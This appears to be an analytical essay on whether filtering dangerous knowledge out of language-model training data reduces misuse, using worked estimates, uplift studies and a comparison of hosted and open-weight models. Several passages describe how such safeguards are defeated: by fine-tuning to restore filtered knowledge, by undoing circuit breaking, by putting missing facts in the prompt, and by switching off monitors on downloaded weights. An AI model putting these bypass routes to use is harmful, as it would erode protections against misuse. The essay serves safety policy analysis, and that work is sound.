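Using the average user's knowledge can underestimate how many users could supply several missing facts. Suppose 10% of users are experts who know everything, and each of the others has a 10% chance of knowing any particular fact. On average, a user knows a given fact 19% of the time. If we treated three missing facts as independent, we would estimate that 0.19³, or 0.7%, of users can supply all three. The true figure is about 10%, nearly all of them experts, which is about 15 times the estimate.

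These examples hold c fixed, but a model might use five supplied facts less reliably than one. That would make the filter more effective, at least until the user works through the facts one step at a time.

### Knowing what to supply

One argument for filtering is that a user has to know which fact is missing to supply it. This argument is good when the model fails without revealing why. For example, a user with no medical training might not notice that Rathi and Radford's filtered models were misusing medical terms.

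Removing one fact protects less against misuse than filtering out a broad topic if the model understands the rest of the chain. When the model reasons in writing, its reasoning may identify the missing fact, such as whom Russ married, which tells the user what to look up. If the model has a search tool, it may look up the fact itself. A model that lacks the whole field may not be able to identify what it is missing.

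A user who knows that Russ married Hay can also ask where Hay was born without telling the model about the marriage. The model then never combines the two facts, so its ability to do so is irrelevant.

### If the user can search, does the model add anything?

O'Brien and colleagues suggested in a footnote to Deep Ignorance that a model with a search tool probably offers little extra help, since a person could use the same tool without the model. On this view, a high q is less worrying than it looks, because people who can supply the fact don't need the model.

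O'Brien took this back in autumn 2026, writing that he had relied too heavily on how people used chatbots in the summer of 2025. He pointed out that he knows how to program but still gets "tremendous uplift" from a group of Claude agents that automate his experiments around the clock. People can benefit from a system that does a task for them even if they could do it themselves.

Some experimental evidence supports his view. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) compared novices who had language models with novices who had only the internet, on biology problems done at a computer. Those with models were about four times as accurate. They also beat experts who had only the internet on three of the four problem sets that had expert scores. The models alone often did better than the novices using them, so the novices weren't getting the most out of the models.

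This counts against the idea that search makes a model redundant, but it doesn't show how useful a filtered model would be. Casper and colleagues note that no one has tested how a model that lacks knowledge of a field compares with one that has it when both can search, on complex real tasks. Human experts search their own fields better than outsiders do, and the same may be true of models. If so, filtering would lower c even for users with good search tools, because the model would search for the wrong things or misread what it found.

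### Practical skill

A correct answer is often only a small part of a real task. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to complete a series of biology tasks by hand. All of them could use the internet, and half could also use the leading language models of mid-2025 without the usual safety classifiers.

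Four of the 77 people with models completed the main sequence, compared with five of the 76 without. People with models got further through most of the individual procedures. The combined estimate was that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource. The result is good evidence that answering questions and doing laboratory work are different things, though much stronger models have come out since.

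The practical difficulty of acting on an answer limits the danger from the unfiltered model as well as the filtered one, though defenders of filtering sometimes treat it as a point in filtering's favour. Suppose only 5% of the 1,000 users have the skill to act on a correct answer. The unfiltered model then leads to 45 successes, instead of the 900 it would lead to if every user had the skill. If 5% of users can supply the missing fact, independently of their skill, the filtered model leads to about two. The filter still cuts successes by 95%, but it prevents about 43 of them instead of 855.

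However, people with the practical skill are probably also more likely to know the missing fact. If the 50 people with the skill are the same 50 who know the fact, the filtered model still leads to 45 successes, so the filter prevents nothing. A filter is most useful against people who have the skill but lack the fact, and nobody seems to have measured how common they are.

### Hosted services and open weights

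A company that runs a model on its own computers can address the fourth premise by inspecting prompts, attached documents and search results, closing accounts, and checking who its customers are. Suppose 900 of 1,000 attempts at the harmful task originally succeeded. If 80% of users can supply the missing fact, but the company blocks nine out of ten attempts to use it for that task, 72 successes remain.

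Adding the filter to such monitoring helps most when the fact is hard to find. If monitoring also blocked nine out of ten attempts with an unfiltered model, 90 successes would remain. Adding the filter would reduce that to four or five if only 5% of users could supply the fact, but would make little difference if the fact were easy to find. O'Brien and colleagues argue that filtering is useful for hosted models for a similar reason, since classifiers that check prompts are unlikely to stop every attack.

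A company that hosts its model can also reserve a sensitive database, or a different model, for users it trusts. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) describes a training method that confines sensitive knowledge to a small part of the weights. The developer can then delete that part from the public version and keep it for trusted users.

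None of this works once people can download the weights. Casper and colleagues explain that users can switch off any monitor that comes with the model, and the developer cannot see what they type. The developer also cannot take the model back. When outside testers found problems with an update to GPT-4o in April 2025, OpenAI returned to an earlier version. It could not have done that with its open-weight model, which people were downloading more than three million times a month.

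Someone with the weights can also supply the missing knowledge by fine-tuning. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models resisted this fairly well, and still performed worse than the unfiltered model after 10,000 training steps on about 300 million tokens of relevant text. But the attack took only about 17 hours on two graphics processors, and the researchers acknowledge that anyone able to run it could probably run it for longer. They think finding good training text would be harder, though Casper and colleagues are unsure how much of a barrier that is.

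The suppression method of Glarou and Jaggi makes it even harder to put a whole field back into the weights. In a model with a billion parameters, recovering medical knowledge took over 20 times as much fine-tuning text as it did after filtering alone. But a user who needs one fact can type it into the prompt without fine-tuning the model.

The remaining option is to lower c, as circuit breaking does, but that protection doesn't last in open models. O'Brien and colleagues found that fine-tuning on Wikipedia text quickly undid it, even with no attempt to restore the dangerous knowledge. None of their defences worked against fine-tuning on the topic combined with a passage in the prompt.

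Moonshot presented its filtering as a way to release an open model without advancing the frontier of hacking ability. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls filtering promising for making open models harder to tamper with, but notes its costs and errors. O'Brien now worries that companies treat it as a robust solution, and that his own paper painted "a too rosy picture". He thinks an open model is safe only if it can neither learn the dangerous knowledge nor reason about it when someone puts it in the prompt, and nobody yet knows how to build such a model.
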